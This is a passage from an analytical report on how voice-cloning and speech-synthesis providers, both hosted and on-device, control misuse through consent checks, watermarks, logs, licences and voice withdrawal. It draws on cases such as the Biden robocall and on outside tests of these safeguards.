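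Fast delivery also makes it harder to check audio before the listener hears it. Alania-2 splits text into chunks of at most 140 characters and starts sending the first chunk before it has finished generating it. The software checks later chunks for long pauses, missing speech and similar faults, but sends a chunk unchecked if waiting would interrupt the audio. These checks cover sound quality, but a provider screening finished audio for misuse would face the same choice between interrupting the audio and sending it unchecked. Screening the text before generating speech is easier when a customer submits a whole chapter, as the publisher does, than when a language model is still generating the reply.

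### Marking the audio

The provider generates the audio on its own machines, so it can mark every clip before the customer receives it. According to Constantin, Google puts its SynthID watermark, an inaudible signal that a matching detector can recognise, into all audio from its Gemini models. Cloned voices also carry provenance metadata in C2PA, a standard format for signed information about how a file was made. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* shows that the previous model already had the watermark in April 2026.

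Metadata is stored in the file, so it doesn't reach someone who hears the voice over the phone. This matters for Gemini in particular, because its API can deliver speech in the formats that telephone networks use. A watermark is part of the sound, so it is more likely to reach the listener, but the listener needs a detector to notice it.

A mark that is the same in every clip shows which company's model produced the speech, but not which customer asked for it. To trace a suspicious recording to an account, the provider needs either a different mark for each customer or a record of what it generated.

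PatientDesk AI labels each response as AI-generated in the response's header, the technical information sent with the audio, but does not yet watermark the audio itself. The customer's software can read the label, but listeners will not receive it unless the customer passes it on.

### Keeping records without keeping everything

Suppose the fraudster gets through every check and calls the victim's mother, who reports the call the next day. If the provider has kept its logs, it can search them for the words she remembers, find the account and the voice, and look for other victims. Without logs, it may not be able to tell whether the voice came from its service.

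But if the customer were a hospital, the same logs could contain patients' symptoms, drugs and appointments. Some providers therefore offer zero data retention, which means they do not keep the content of a customer's requests after processing them.

OpenAI's zero data retention option is incompatible with creating a custom voice, whether from a recording or a description. Speech from GPT-Live, its model for spoken conversation, is eligible, but customers who choose the option do not get stored recordings of their sessions.

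OpenAI does not explain the division in its guide, but there are practical reasons for it. A saved voice has to be stored, and a consent recording is useful as evidence only if the provider keeps it. OpenAI may therefore have good records of where a voice came from but none of what it was used to say. It would still know from its billing that an account had used the service, and it could screen a conversation as it happened, but it could not review the words after a complaint.

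Storing less data can make it harder to help a victim, even when the provider offers no special privacy terms. PatientDesk AI deletes the recordings for a professional clone seven days after training, and it never stores the numerical descriptions it uses for the speaker match. These are sensible ways to protect biometric data, but if a woman asked a month later whether anyone had cloned her voice, the company would have no stored descriptions to compare it with. It would probably have to generate speech in each customer's cloned voice and compare that with hers.

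Speechify has made the opposite choice for consent and keeps the recording with the voice, so it can play the recording back if a narrator denies having agreed. Its old method required the speaker's email address, but Speechify has dropped this requirement without replacing it. The company now has much better evidence that the speaker agreed, but it may be able to contact them only through the customer.

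### Withdrawing a voice

A provider can stop the use of a hosted voice immediately. OpenAI, for example, returns an error when a customer tries to use a deleted or revoked voice, and the customer has no copy of the model to keep using.

Deleting a voice or suspending an account can prevent only future speech. If the publisher has already made 40 hours of audiobooks, deleting the voice does not remove them from anyone's phone. It also does not delete the narrator's original recording from the publisher's computer, and the publisher could take that recording to another service. A suspended fraudster can also take a recording to another service, or open a new account with a different card.

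Who can request deletion also matters. The voice belongs to the publisher's account, so the publisher can delete it at any time. The narrator has no account, may not know which company's model the publisher used, and would have to persuade either the publisher or the provider to delete the voice. The victim of a fraudulent clone is in a worse position because the fraudster holds the account.

New rules do not necessarily apply to existing voices. When Speechify switched off declared consent, it left existing clones alone, so customers can still use voices for which the only evidence of consent is a name and an email address that somebody typed in. Requiring new recordings would have fixed this, but it would also have broken products whose speakers had moved on, fallen ill or died.

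### When the customer is another company

So far the publisher has used the service itself, but many API customers build an app and let their own users make the requests. If the publisher launched a website where parents could clone their own voices to read bedtime stories, the provider would have one account and one API key for perhaps 50,000 people, and it would know only what the publisher's software sent.

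Consent checks still work to some extent, because the provider can analyse the recording no matter who sends it. But the publisher's website displays the phrase, records the parent and sends the recording to the provider. With Speechify, the website also supplies the speaker's name. The provider can check that the the person who read the phrase is the person in the sample, but not that the name is right or that the parent understood what they were agreeing to.

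Limits on the number of voices give a hosted service some control over apps. OpenAI counts the voices that an application creates for its customers towards the same cap of 100 described voices per organisation. Its cap of 20 voices made from recordings means the bedtime-story website could not give each parent a clone. Google's cap of 200 per project would also be too low, though the website might get round it with Google's seven-day keys, because the client manages them. These caps suit a company that needs a few voices for its own products, but they push anyone who wants to clone the voices of the general public towards a special agreement or a less restrictive provider.

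The intermediary also makes patterns of misuse harder to detect. A person who makes 300 scam calls through their own account stands out, but the same calls may go unnoticed among a million requests from a popular app, particularly if the app sends no identifier for each user. The provider can require an identifier, which can be a code instead of a name to protect privacy, but it still has to rely on the app's developer to assign the codes honestly and to know who is behind them.

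Suspension also becomes much less precise. The provider can revoke a fraudster's own voice ID, but if the fraudster uses a preset voice shared by all the app's users, the provider has to ask the app's developer to find and remove them. If the developer does not respond, the provider can only suspend the whole account, which also cuts off thousands of parents who use the app for bedtime stories and have done nothing wrong.

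## How well has control through hosted services worked?

Hosted services have done poorly at preventing people from cloning voices without permission. They have done somewhat better at tracing misuse to an account, though in the best-documented case an outside company raised the alarm. Closing an account stops further use of it, but the person who wanted the fake speech may never have had one.

The public evidence probably makes prevention look less effective than it is. When a service refuses to clone a voice, journalists have nothing to report, and only the provider can count the refusals.

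### ElevenLabs in early 2023

ElevenLabs opened a public beta of its voice-cloning service in January 2023. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan soon shared fake clips of celebrities, including one of the actor Emma Watson reading from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), the company stopped free users from creating custom voices, launched a tool to detect AI-generated audio, and banned accounts that people had reported for harmful content. It was also considering identity checks and manual approval of every cloning request.

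Anyone could clone a voice without paying until the abuse became public. Requiring payment means that each new account costs money, and it usually gives the provider a card number. Banning reported accounts is weaker because someone must first hear the clip, recognise it as fake and complain.

ElevenLabs also said that it could trace any clip it had generated to a specific user. A group of trolls published voice actors' personal details and harassed them with synthetic voices, which the trolls claimed to have made with ElevenLabs. The company told the technology site Motherboard that only one of the clips came from its software, and that this clip did not contain the victims' addresses. Good records can help a provider establish whether or not a clip came from its service. But nobody outside ElevenLabs could check its answer, which also didn't identify the tool used to make the other clips.

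### The robocall imitating President Biden

On 20 January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI software. Just 76 minutes later, Carpenter sent back two recordings in a copy of President Biden's voice, for which he received $150. The next evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls that played the message, which told voters to "save your vote for the November election". These details come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, set out its case against Kramer.

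ElevenLabs did not prevent Carpenter from using its software to clone President Biden's voice. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*, reported that the company required a credit card for cloning. Its rules allowed copies of politicians' voices if listeners could clearly tell that the clip was a parody. The card requirement did not deter Carpenter. The parody rule depends on how listeners understand a clip, so it is hard to enforce before anyone has heard the clip.

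Other common safeguards might not have helped either. Kramer's script contained no threat or request for money, so a filter for scam phrases would probably have let it through. Carpenter later said he had thought Kramer worked for Biden, according to Fortune (2024). If he did believe that, he could have in good faith ticked a box saying he had permission.

ElevenLabs had little capacity to check clips by hand. Five of its 40 staff moderated content, and its service had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. Listening full-time for a year, those five could have heard roughly 1% of it.

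### Linking the recording to ElevenLabs

Bloomberg reporters got the recording from the state attorney general's office the day after the calls and ran it through ElevenLabs' detector. The tool gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. A moderator on the company's support forum said the detector could recognise ElevenLabs audio only in the original file, and the reporters had only a recording of a phone call.

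Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, had more success. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, describes what it did:

1. It removed silence, noise and music from the 39-second clip and reduced the rest to telephone quality.
2. It cut the audio into 155 segments of a quarter of a second and scored each for signs of synthesis. After the first two seconds, the scores stayed in the range that Pindrop treats as artificial.
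3. It turned the traces that synthesis leaves in the sound into a list of numbers, which it calls a "fakeprint", and compared this with 122 speech engines.

Pindrop put the likelihood that the audio came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components" at 99%. It then ran its cleaned version through ElevenLabs' detector, which now gave a likelihood of 84%. The second result somewhat supports the first, but Pindrop had already settled on ElevenLabs when it ran the check and was advertising its own product.

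Pindrop published its findings on 25 January. By 27 January, ElevenLabs had traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Murphy and colleagues. ElevenLabs said only that it could not comment on specific incidents.

### What the provider's records added

If the unnamed source was right, ElevenLabs found the account within six days of the calls. Pindrop's analysis could not have identified the customer, because it only identifies the speech engine. ElevenLabs said in 2023 that it could trace clips to users, and it seems to have done so here, though only after outsiders had pointed to the company.

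The authorities found Kramer a different way, by tracing the calls. Phone companies keep records of which company handed them each call, and an industry body called the Industry Traceback Group can follow these records backwards. The trace led first to Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put many of the calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which named Voice Broadcasting, the company that had made the calls for Kramer. The rest of the evidence came from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer.

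It is unclear whether ElevenLabs' records helped this investigation. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office named Life Corporation in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), published ten days after the reported suspension, but could not confirm that the message came from ElevenLabs. In September, the FCC stated that Carpenter had used ElevenLabs, citing Pindrop's analysis and an NBC News report. Carpenter himself had gone to NBC with the story in February. ElevenLabs may have helped investigators in confidence, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether it had passed on the customer's payment details.

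The phone trace would also have worked if Carpenter had used a model on his own laptop. A provider's records matter more when a fake spreads without a traceable phone call, for example as an anonymous upload. They could also show whether the same account had made other fakes.

### Stopping a repeat

Suspending the account would have stopped Carpenter from using it again, but Kramer could have paid someone else to make another recording. Phone companies had a similar problem. Lingo suspended service to Life Corporation, which was two companies away from Kramer, who had ordered the calls.

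Regulators penalized those who sent the calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false caller ID, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. A state jury then acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, although he admitted creating the robocalls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

In a separate civil case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed an order against further calls of this kind, because Kramer's attitude made it likely he would continue. The judge banned him nationwide from the same conduct and awarded three voters $7,500 each. Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

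The court's ban applies to Kramer whichever voice model he uses and whoever operates it for him. No provider's suspension could cover all of that, but a provider can act within days, and the court order came almost two years after the calls.

ElevenLabs could also change its rules for everyone at once. By May 2024 it was blocking attempts to clone American and British politicians.

### Testing the services from outside

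The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, revealed that block in *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). It tested six tools by trying to make them speak false statements in the voices of eight politicians. In one example, Donald Trump warned people not to vote because of a bomb threat. The tools produced the requested audio in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. Speechify and PlayHT each did so in all 40 attempts.

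ElevenLabs was the only one of the six services that recognised any politicians and refused to clone them. But it still cloned Emmanuel Macron of France and the EU politicians Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, according to OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024). Blocking particular voices protects only people the provider has thought to list, so it cannot protect ordinary people.

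In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined how well voice-cloning companies protect ordinary people. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with six products. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

| Product | Safeguard | How a user could get past it |
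|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A declaration, such as a ticked box, of the right to clone the voice | Make the declaration |
| Lovo | The same | The same |
| PlayHT | The same | The same |
| Speechify | The same | The same |
| Resemble AI | A recording made live, with no uploads | Play an old recording from a computer |
| Descript | A consent statement read by the speaker | Have a clone from another service read it |

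The researchers bypassed Resemble AI's safeguard, according to NBC Miami. Descript's safeguard was the best of the six, but CCDH's researchers had already bypassed it in 2024 using a voice clone from a service with weaker safeguards.

Customers could also stay nearly anonymous. Claburn reported that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account.

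Both tests have limits. Consumer Reports used a small sample and relied partly on companies' own reports, and not all of the companies replied, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. More importantly, the tests measured only whether a service would make the clone. A provider could let a clone through and still notice later that an account was making hundreds of scam calls. A Consumer Reports employee who had agreed to the test would never trigger that check.

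### What the companies have changed

ElevenLabs told Axios in April 2026 that it blocked clones of celebrities and public figures and used software and human reviewers to look for policy violations (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). These measures address the political fakes of 2024 better than they address Consumer Reports' complaint that a private person's voice had no protection beyond the customer's word. Reviewers who see an account's activity might catch a scam in progress, but they have no obvious way to know whether a private person agreed to have their voice cloned.

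PlayHT, one of the two worst performers in CCDH's test, closed at the end of 2025 for reasons unrelated to safety.

Speechify changed its safeguards most visibly, after another bad result. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the consumer group prepared with law students at UCLA, describes tests of Speechify's website for making voice-overs, Speechify Studio. The testers cloned both a private person and a public figure. They also gave the service scripts from known scams, including:

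- a delivery company demanding an unpaid fee of $1.45,
- a boss who needs five gift cards for a client,
- a tax official threatening criminal charges, and
- a frightened grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail.

Speechify generated all of them without a warning. The testers then cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the New Hampshire message, two and a half years after the original.

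By this time Studio displayed a script for the speaker to read, but it accepted a recording of different words when the testers played one. Users could also skip the step by uploading a file. A safeguard like this may be worse than a tick box because it appears to verify consent but doesn't.

The complaint asks regulators to act against Speechify, so its case is put as strongly as possible. For example, its claim that bad actors can open accounts under false names and leave no trail to a real person probably goes too far, since cloning required a paid Studio plan and the company should have had payment details. The tests are more convincing, because the complaint includes the scam scripts and anyone with an account could repeat the tests.

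Seven weeks later, Speechify introduced the single-use phrases and speaker match for its API. The complaint may have prompted the change, or the company may already have been working on it. The new system checks the spoken words, which Studio did not do in July. But it applies to software that uses the API, and the complaint was about the website, so the change does not show that Speechify has fixed Studio.

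### The missing numbers

The best evidence on prevention would come from the providers. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED how many users they had banned for scams and how they kept those users from coming back. She also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent they had detected, and how many of these they caught before the service produced a voice.

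A service prevents misuse if it detects the attempt before the voice is created, but detection afterwards may come too late for a victim. If a service caught 900 attempts beforehand and 100 afterwards, that would be a good record only if it had missed few others, and its own figures could not show how many it had missed. Outside tests give some idea of that number, so the service's figures and outside tests are much more useful together.

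Hassan also asked ElevenLabs for its success rate in blocking clones of the public figures on its "no-go voices" list. This rate should be easier to measure, because the company could try to clone each listed person's voice from a range of recordings and count how many attempts were blocked.

### What incident collections show

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), the largest published study of harm from synthetic speech, covers far more than the well-known political cases. Hutiri and colleagues searched three public databases of AI incidents and one internal collection for cases from 2019 to 2023, and found 35 in which they could trace harm to speech generation. They labelled each case with the harm, the people affected, those responsible and their motives, and revised the labels several times as patterns emerged.

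Twenty of the 35 incidents were classified as impersonation, the most familiar problem. But in five incidents, companies had used voice actors' recordings to build synthetic voices, in some cases under contracts signed long before current AI, including one from 2005. Controls on customers cannot prevent this harm, because the company that makes or sells the voice is responsible for it.

The count of 35 is a poor measure of how often people misuse synthetic speech. In two of the incidents, journalists cloned their own voices to show that they could fool a bank or tax office, and nobody lost any money. One other entry covers a series of hoax calls across the United States, in which callers used synthetic voices to report bomb threats and other emergencies so that armed police would respond.

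More recent totals have a similar problem. Global News reported in 2024 that an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had recorded a 679% annual rise in incidents involving human voices since March 2023. Cloning tools had become much easier to use, but journalists had also become much more interested in them. The FBI put losses from AI-related scams at $893 million in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). That total does not show how much was lost to scams that used cloned voices.

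None of these sources shows how much of the abuse came from hosted services and how much from models on people's own machines. Hutiri and colleagues classify users of both open-source models and commercial products as "deployers", because they were studying who caused the harm and why. Their 35 incidents therefore cannot show whether keeping a model on a server reduces misuse.

### Why hosted services stand out

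When someone has identified the tool used, it has mostly been a hosted service, particularly ElevenLabs. Besides the Biden robocall, Pindrop linked ElevenLabs to a fake YouTube live stream in which a copy of Elon Musk's voice talked about US politics and cryptocurrency for more than six minutes, according to *Pindrop tracks down the source of Kamala Harris deepfake*. This may be partly because ElevenLabs was popular and worked well, but the way investigators identify tools also makes hosted ones easier to find.

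An analyst can match a recording only to an engine they have samples from. Pindrop had samples from 122 engines, which probably covered the popular services well, but someone with a model's weights can retrain it until its output no longer resembles the samples. Siwei Lyu, an academic expert who also examined the Biden recording, told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs' detector was one of the first he checked because so many people used the software. Starting there is sensible, but it makes investigators more likely to identify audio from ElevenLabs than audio from an obscure downloaded model.

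A hosted provider can also confirm the match by checking its records, and if it suspends the account, reporters have something definite to write about. If a fraudster used a downloaded model, no company has a record of the request. The investigation may conclude only that the voice was AI-generated, and the case then enters the databases with no tool named.

Researchers' choice of products adds to the impression. CCDH and Consumer Reports tested commercial products because the companies that sell them have safeguards to test and can be persuaded to improve them. There would be little point in running the same test on an open-weight cloning model, since a user can remove any safeguard that comes with it.

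Hosted services may have accounted for most voice-cloning abuse in 2023 and 2024, when they were easier to use and usually sounded better than models a fraudster could run at home. That advantage has since shrunk with models such as Pocket TTS and ZONOS3-Mini. If fraudsters have moved to these models, reports about hosted services could fall while total fraud stayed the same or rose. A provider could not tell whether a customer had been deterred or had switched to a downloaded model.

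## How does licensed on-device distribution work, and what control does the licensor keep?

A company that licenses a speech engine for cars or medical devices does not normally see the text that the engine reads aloud, so it cannot screen scripts or close a fraudster's account as a hosted provider can. It has most of its control before delivery, when it chooses its customers, decides which voices to supply and agrees a contract. After delivery, software locks can enforce part of that contract.

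### The contract and the licence file

According to the specification for ReadSpeaker's embedded engine, dated 24 March (ReadSpeaker, 2026), the customer gets the engine for a particular platform, such as Android or iOS, and the files for the voices it has licensed. A separate contract sets out what the customer may do with them, and a licence file supplied with the engine enforces some of the terms.

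| Subject | What the contract settles | Does the licence file enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The app or device that may speak, usually by name and description | No |
| Voices | Which voices the customer may use | Yes |
| Duration | How long the customer may use the engine | Yes |
| Technical limits | For example, the speed of synthesis | Not among the functions listed |

Beyond the voices and the duration, ReadSpeaker relies on "trust that the customer will not exceed the specified use".

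Suppose a company licenses one English voice for an infusion pump, and an engineer later copies the engine and its licence file into a talking toy that runs the same operating system. The engine would probably still work, because the licence covers the voice and has not expired. ReadSpeaker might notice the toy in a shop and demand payment or end the contract, but nothing in the specification suggests that its software would report the second product.

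The specification does not mention a device count either, although ReadSpeaker's fees depend partly on the number of licences. The company presumably relies on the manufacturer's sales figures. Picovoice sells its on-device engines by subscription and tracks usage automatically, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For its speech-recognition engine, Leopard, each customer has a secret access key that also checks whether usage is within the account's limits, according to Picovoice's developer instructions. This count is useful for billing and might reveal a sudden surge, but it is little help in detecting misuse, because ten minutes of scam calls adds as much to the total as ten minutes of recipes.

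The expiry date is potentially the most powerful term in the table, because a licence file can enforce it on a device that never connects to a network. It is awkward for long-lived products such as cars, whose manufacturer would not want the speech engine to stop working three years after sale. The licensor and manufacturer therefore have to agree whether the expiry date limits how long the manufacturer may keep installing the engine or how long installed copies will run. ReadSpeaker's phrase, "duration of permitted use", could mean either.

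### Permission to ship and permission to publish

A manufacturer also needs permission to pass copies on to its buyers. ElevenLabs' *OEM Terms*, written for companies that build its services into their own products, let a customer "bundle, make available and sublicense" those services only if the customer's main agreement expressly allows it. A sublicense passes on part of the manufacturer's own permission, so that a car buyer, for example, can lawfully use the voice in the car.

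The manufacturer normally has to pass on restrictions to drivers too, such as a ban on copying the software out of the car. Few drivers will read them. If a driver ignores them, the licensor has no account to close and may not know the driver's name. The restrictions are more useful against a business that copies the software on a large scale, because the licensor can probably find the business and has a reason to sue it.

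Permission to ship the engine does not necessarily include permission to publish its audio. A satnav maker might have the right to install a voice in every unit but not to use the same voice in a television advertisement. An audiobook publisher usually needs only the right to publish audio, because it sells recordings and has no reason to give listeners the engine. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* let paying customers use the hosted service commercially, while the OEM Terms govern bundling the service into another product.

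The boundary can be unclear even to a careful developer. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *AVSpeechSynthesizer system voices (SLA clarification)*, the developer of a commercial app asked whether it could store speech from the iPhone's built-in voices so that users could skip backwards and forwards. The audio would never leave the app. The iPhone licence restricts voices that users clone from themselves, but the developer could find no specific rule about the built-in ones. The accepted answer was that the voices belong to Apple and that nobody may resell them as their own, which did not address temporary storage. It is unclear whether the person who gave that answer spoke for Apple.

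A speech engine can do little to enforce a limit on publishing. ReadSpeaker's embedded engine produces audio in common formats, including WAV, which the customer's software can play or save, so the licensor depends on the contract. Unauthorized publishing can be easier to discover than an extra copy of the engine, which people outside the company may never notice, because the speaker or a colleague may hear an advertisement that uses the voice.

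### How Microsoft vets its customers

Microsoft relies more heavily on choosing its customers. Developers have to apply to use its embedded speech, and they get instructions for downloading the voices only after passing a review. According to Microsoft's *Limited Access to embedded Speech*, only companies that work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible. They choose a use when they register, can use the engine only for that purpose, and may have to verify their information again later. This access page is older than Microsoft's developer guide, but the guide still lists the review as a requirement.

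The rule keeps out anyone who has only an email address and a stolen card. It also keeps out small developers with good products, perhaps including someone building a communication aid alone. Microsoft knows much less about what customers do after approval. A second verification could reveal that a customer has changed its product, but mainly if the customer answers honestly. Microsoft also provides a link for reporting abuse, which depends on a member of the public recognising that a voice comes from Microsoft's engine.

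The approved developer downloads the voice files, and the developer's program opens each one by supplying the voice's name and a licence string, which works much like a password. Microsoft does not say in the guide whether the string expires or whether it can cancel the string for devices already sold. Most languages come with one female voice, one male voice or both, and the guide does not describe a way to add a voice from a recording.

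For two of the three programming languages it covers, the guide also requires a telemetry package, which is software that can send its maker information about how a program runs. The guide does not specify what this package reports. It might be little more than error counts, so its presence is not evidence that Microsoft can read the text a device turns into speech. A device that stays offline cannot send anything.

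Microsoft also offers a hybrid mode, which combines the embedded engine with its cloud service. For speech synthesis, the two run in parallel and the software chooses between the results based on how fast they arrive. So the text presumably goes to Microsoft whenever the car has a connection, even if the driver hears the local voice. This lets Microsoft apply the controls of a hosted service, but removes the privacy that leads some customers to buy an embedded engine.

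Hybrid mode also complicates suspension. If Microsoft closed the customer's cloud account, the local engine would probably take over, as it does when the car loses its connection in a tunnel. To stop speech synthesis in the car, Microsoft would also need a way to disable the embedded licence.

### ElevenLabs moves part of its service offline

ElevenLabs, which built its business on hosted cloning, announced on-premise and on-device versions of its speech models in April 2026 (Swankie, *ElevenLabs Expands AI Deployment to On-Premise and Device*, 10 April 2026). The on-premise version is for governments and other organisations that want to run the models on their own servers. The on-device version is for products such as cars and wearables, where the model has to work offline on limited hardware.

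ElevenLabs says in *Enterprise voice AI, deployed locally* that it designed its local models for the environments they run in instead of repackaging its cloud model. Companies could join a waiting list for both the on-premise and on-device versions. According to ElevenLabs' *On-prem deployment for enterprise voice AI*, the on-premise version can convert text to speech and speech to text in more than 30 languages without sending any data out. ElevenLabs has published much less about the on-device version, other than that it can generate output offline.

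On-device customers can have custom voices, but ElevenLabs describes these as developed with its own audio team and does not mention a tool that lets customers clone voices offline. If there is no such tool, an ElevenLabs employee could ask whose voice it is before the model leaves the company, a possibility that many users of hosted cloning have not faced. ElevenLabs does not say in the announcement what evidence of consent the team requires.

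It is less certain whether anyone is using the on-device version. ElevenLabs expected the first releases in the first half of 2026. At a summit in Warsaw that year, ElevenLabs (2026) demonstrated a new on-device model running fully offline on consumer hardware. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) announced the company's v4 model on 28 September, and after that launch its page for local deployment was still labelled "Early Access". Selected customers may have received the on-device version by then, but neither the demonstration nor the label shows that a carmaker has sold a vehicle with it.

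Deployment in a customer's cloud account is further along. ElevenLabs' *Private deployments* lists versions for Amazon's and Google's clouds, and prospective customers must sign a confidentiality agreement. Customers with private deployments get the v2 and v2.5 speech models, while users of the hosted service can use v4. ElevenLabs does not explain the gap, but one effect is that a leak from a customer's account would expose an older model.

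ElevenLabs also requires on-premise customers to use servers that support confidential computing, in which the processor protects data and programs while they are in use, even from other software on the same machine. This protects the customer's text and helps stop the customer's own staff from copying the model, but it does not restrict what speech an authorised employee can generate.

### A supplier that includes cloning

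By contrast, the speech company Inworld offers the same instant cloning on-premise as in its cloud service, from samples of 5 to 15 seconds, according to Michael Ermolenko, its co-founder and technology chief, writing in April 2026. He also lists cloning as a feature of ElevenLabs' on-premise version, but ElevenLabs is a competitor, and he may be counting the custom voices it makes with its customers.

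A customer with Inworld's on-premise version could clone an employee's voice on its own servers without Inworld receiving the recording. This is good for privacy, but unless the software contains a consent check, Inworld has to trust the customer to obtain permission. A bank, for example, might clone a willing presenter's voice for its telephone menu, then clone a former employee's voice from an old recording for its training videos without asking her.

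Inworld is also developing an on-device version for phones, computers and games consoles. It was in private preview, so developers had to request access, and the company's description mentions offline speech but not cloning. Nvidia's Magpie model runs offline on Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other machines, with five supplied voices in nine languages, according to the company's *Which TTS models can run on edge hardware or embedded devices*.

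### Cloning under Apple's control

Apple's Personal Voice clones a voice on the user's own device. People at risk of losing their speech can use it to make a synthetic version of their voice, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 made one of iPhone’s wildest, most unique features* reports that Apple improved the feature considerably in iOS 26. Apple makes the device, the operating system and the speech software itself, and does not license the engine to other manufacturers. This gives it more control than a speech company has over its software in another company's car.

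Apple's *visionOS Software License Agreement*, which covers its Vision Pro headset, allows people to clone only their own voice and to use the clone only for personal, non-commercial purposes. It prohibits recording or publishing the cloned voice in a commercial, non-profit or "public sharing" context. The iPhone licence quoted in the forum thread is worded very similarly.

Read literally, these terms would let a woman with motor neurone disease use Personal Voice to talk to her family, but she might breach them by using it to give a paid lecture or by posting a video of her speech at a wedding. Apple would have little reason to pursue her, but a person who depends on a synthetic voice may reasonably want to use it everywhere she would have used her own, and a licence written to prevent abuse does not give her that right.

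Apple also limits other apps' access to a user's Personal Voice. An app can ask to use the voice only if the user has turned on "Allow Apps to Request to Use", according to Spoken AAC's *Which AAC Apps Support Apple Personal Voice?* Personal Voice is not available on Android. Pocket TTS, by comparison, lets users share a cloned voice as a file.

The Apple licence also allows some system files, including voice files, to install automatically even if the user has turned off automatic operating system updates. Apple may do this to address legal or public-safety problems, among other reasons, and it reserves the right to disable features. So if people began to misuse Personal Voice, Apple could probably change or withdraw it on connected devices without hearing the speech they had generated, though devices that stayed offline would keep the old version.

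### Withdrawing a voice from 500,000 cars

In this invented example, a carmaker has sold 500,000 cars that speak in the voice of a performer called Anna. The voice is a preset in a speech engine that runs in the car, and the licensor receives no reports of what the voice says. About 350,000 of the cars can receive updates over the internet. The other 150,000 cannot, because their owners never set up a connection or let the subscription lapse.

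Anna then withdraws her permission, and her contract obliges the licensor to stop using the voice as far as it can. That same day, the licensor can refuse to supply the voice for new cars, but the carmaker needs longer to test a replacement and change the software installed at the factory. Cars waiting at ports and dealerships will still speak in Anna's voice unless someone updates them before sale.

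The carmaker can send the 350,000 connected cars an update that deletes Anna's voice and installs another. The licensor usually can't do this itself, because the carmaker controls the update system. Suppose that 90% of the connected cars install the update within a year, and that mechanics update 30% of the offline cars at garages.

| Cars already sold | Number | Updated within a year | Still using Anna's voice |
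|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 350,000 | 315,000 | 35,000 |
| Offline | 150,000 | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 360,000 | 140,000 |

A year after Anna's decision, 28% of the cars would still be using her voice, and three-quarters of those would be offline. These percentages are guesses, but with real cars the licensor could probably stop future supply quickly, and the carmaker could probably reach most connected cars. The last offline cars might keep the voice until they are scrapped.

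An expiry date in the licence file could also stop Anna's voice in the offline cars, for example after five years, because each car could enforce the date without a connection. But the companies would have to choose the date before selling the car, and could not bring it forward when Anna changed her mind. They would also need to install a second voice in advance, so that the satnav did not go silent during a journey.

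Now suppose Anna has not withdrawn, but someone is misusing her voice. If the carmaker has used it in a television advertisement without permission, the licensor knows whom to contact and can threaten to end the contract. A driver who posts a recording of the car reading out insults is harder to identify. The driver may embarrass Anna, but cannot use the car to imitate a neighbour's voice.

The worst case for the licensor is that someone copies the engine and voice out of a car and uses them on a computer to make scam calls. Updating all 500,000 cars would not affect the copy. The licensor could ask websites to remove the files and try to find the person responsible, but it would have no more technical control over the copy than a developer has over a model that people have downloaded.

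### The same voice on a hosted service

If the cars had instead requested every sentence from a hosted service, the provider could stop all new speech in Anna's voice by disabling the code that identifies it. The carmaker would not need to build an update, and owners would not need to install one. The 150,000 offline cars would never have had speech, so there would be no voice to remove from them.

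Disabling the code would not remove sentences already stored in the cars. "Turn left" might keep playing in Anna's voice while newly generated street names were spoken in a different voice. Articulate, a training-software company, warned customers of a similar problem when it announced that several ElevenLabs voices would be retired in April 2026. Audio already in their courses would keep playing, but they could not create new audio in those voices.

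Hosted providers can withdraw a voice immediately but do not always do so. According to ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?*, people who share a voice through its public library can agree to a notice period of three months to two years, and they earn more for a longer one. During the notice period, customers who have already added the voice can keep using it, and ElevenLabs lets them keep the audio they make. Without a notice period, they lose access to the voice immediately.

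A carmaker would probably want far more than two years, since it might still be selling the model then and would have to support it long afterwards. Anna could ask for a higher fee in return, as library speakers do. She could also ask for an expiry date, a replacement voice in every car and a promise to update connected cars within a fixed time. These terms are much easier to agree before the first car leaves the factory.

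### Where the protection comes from

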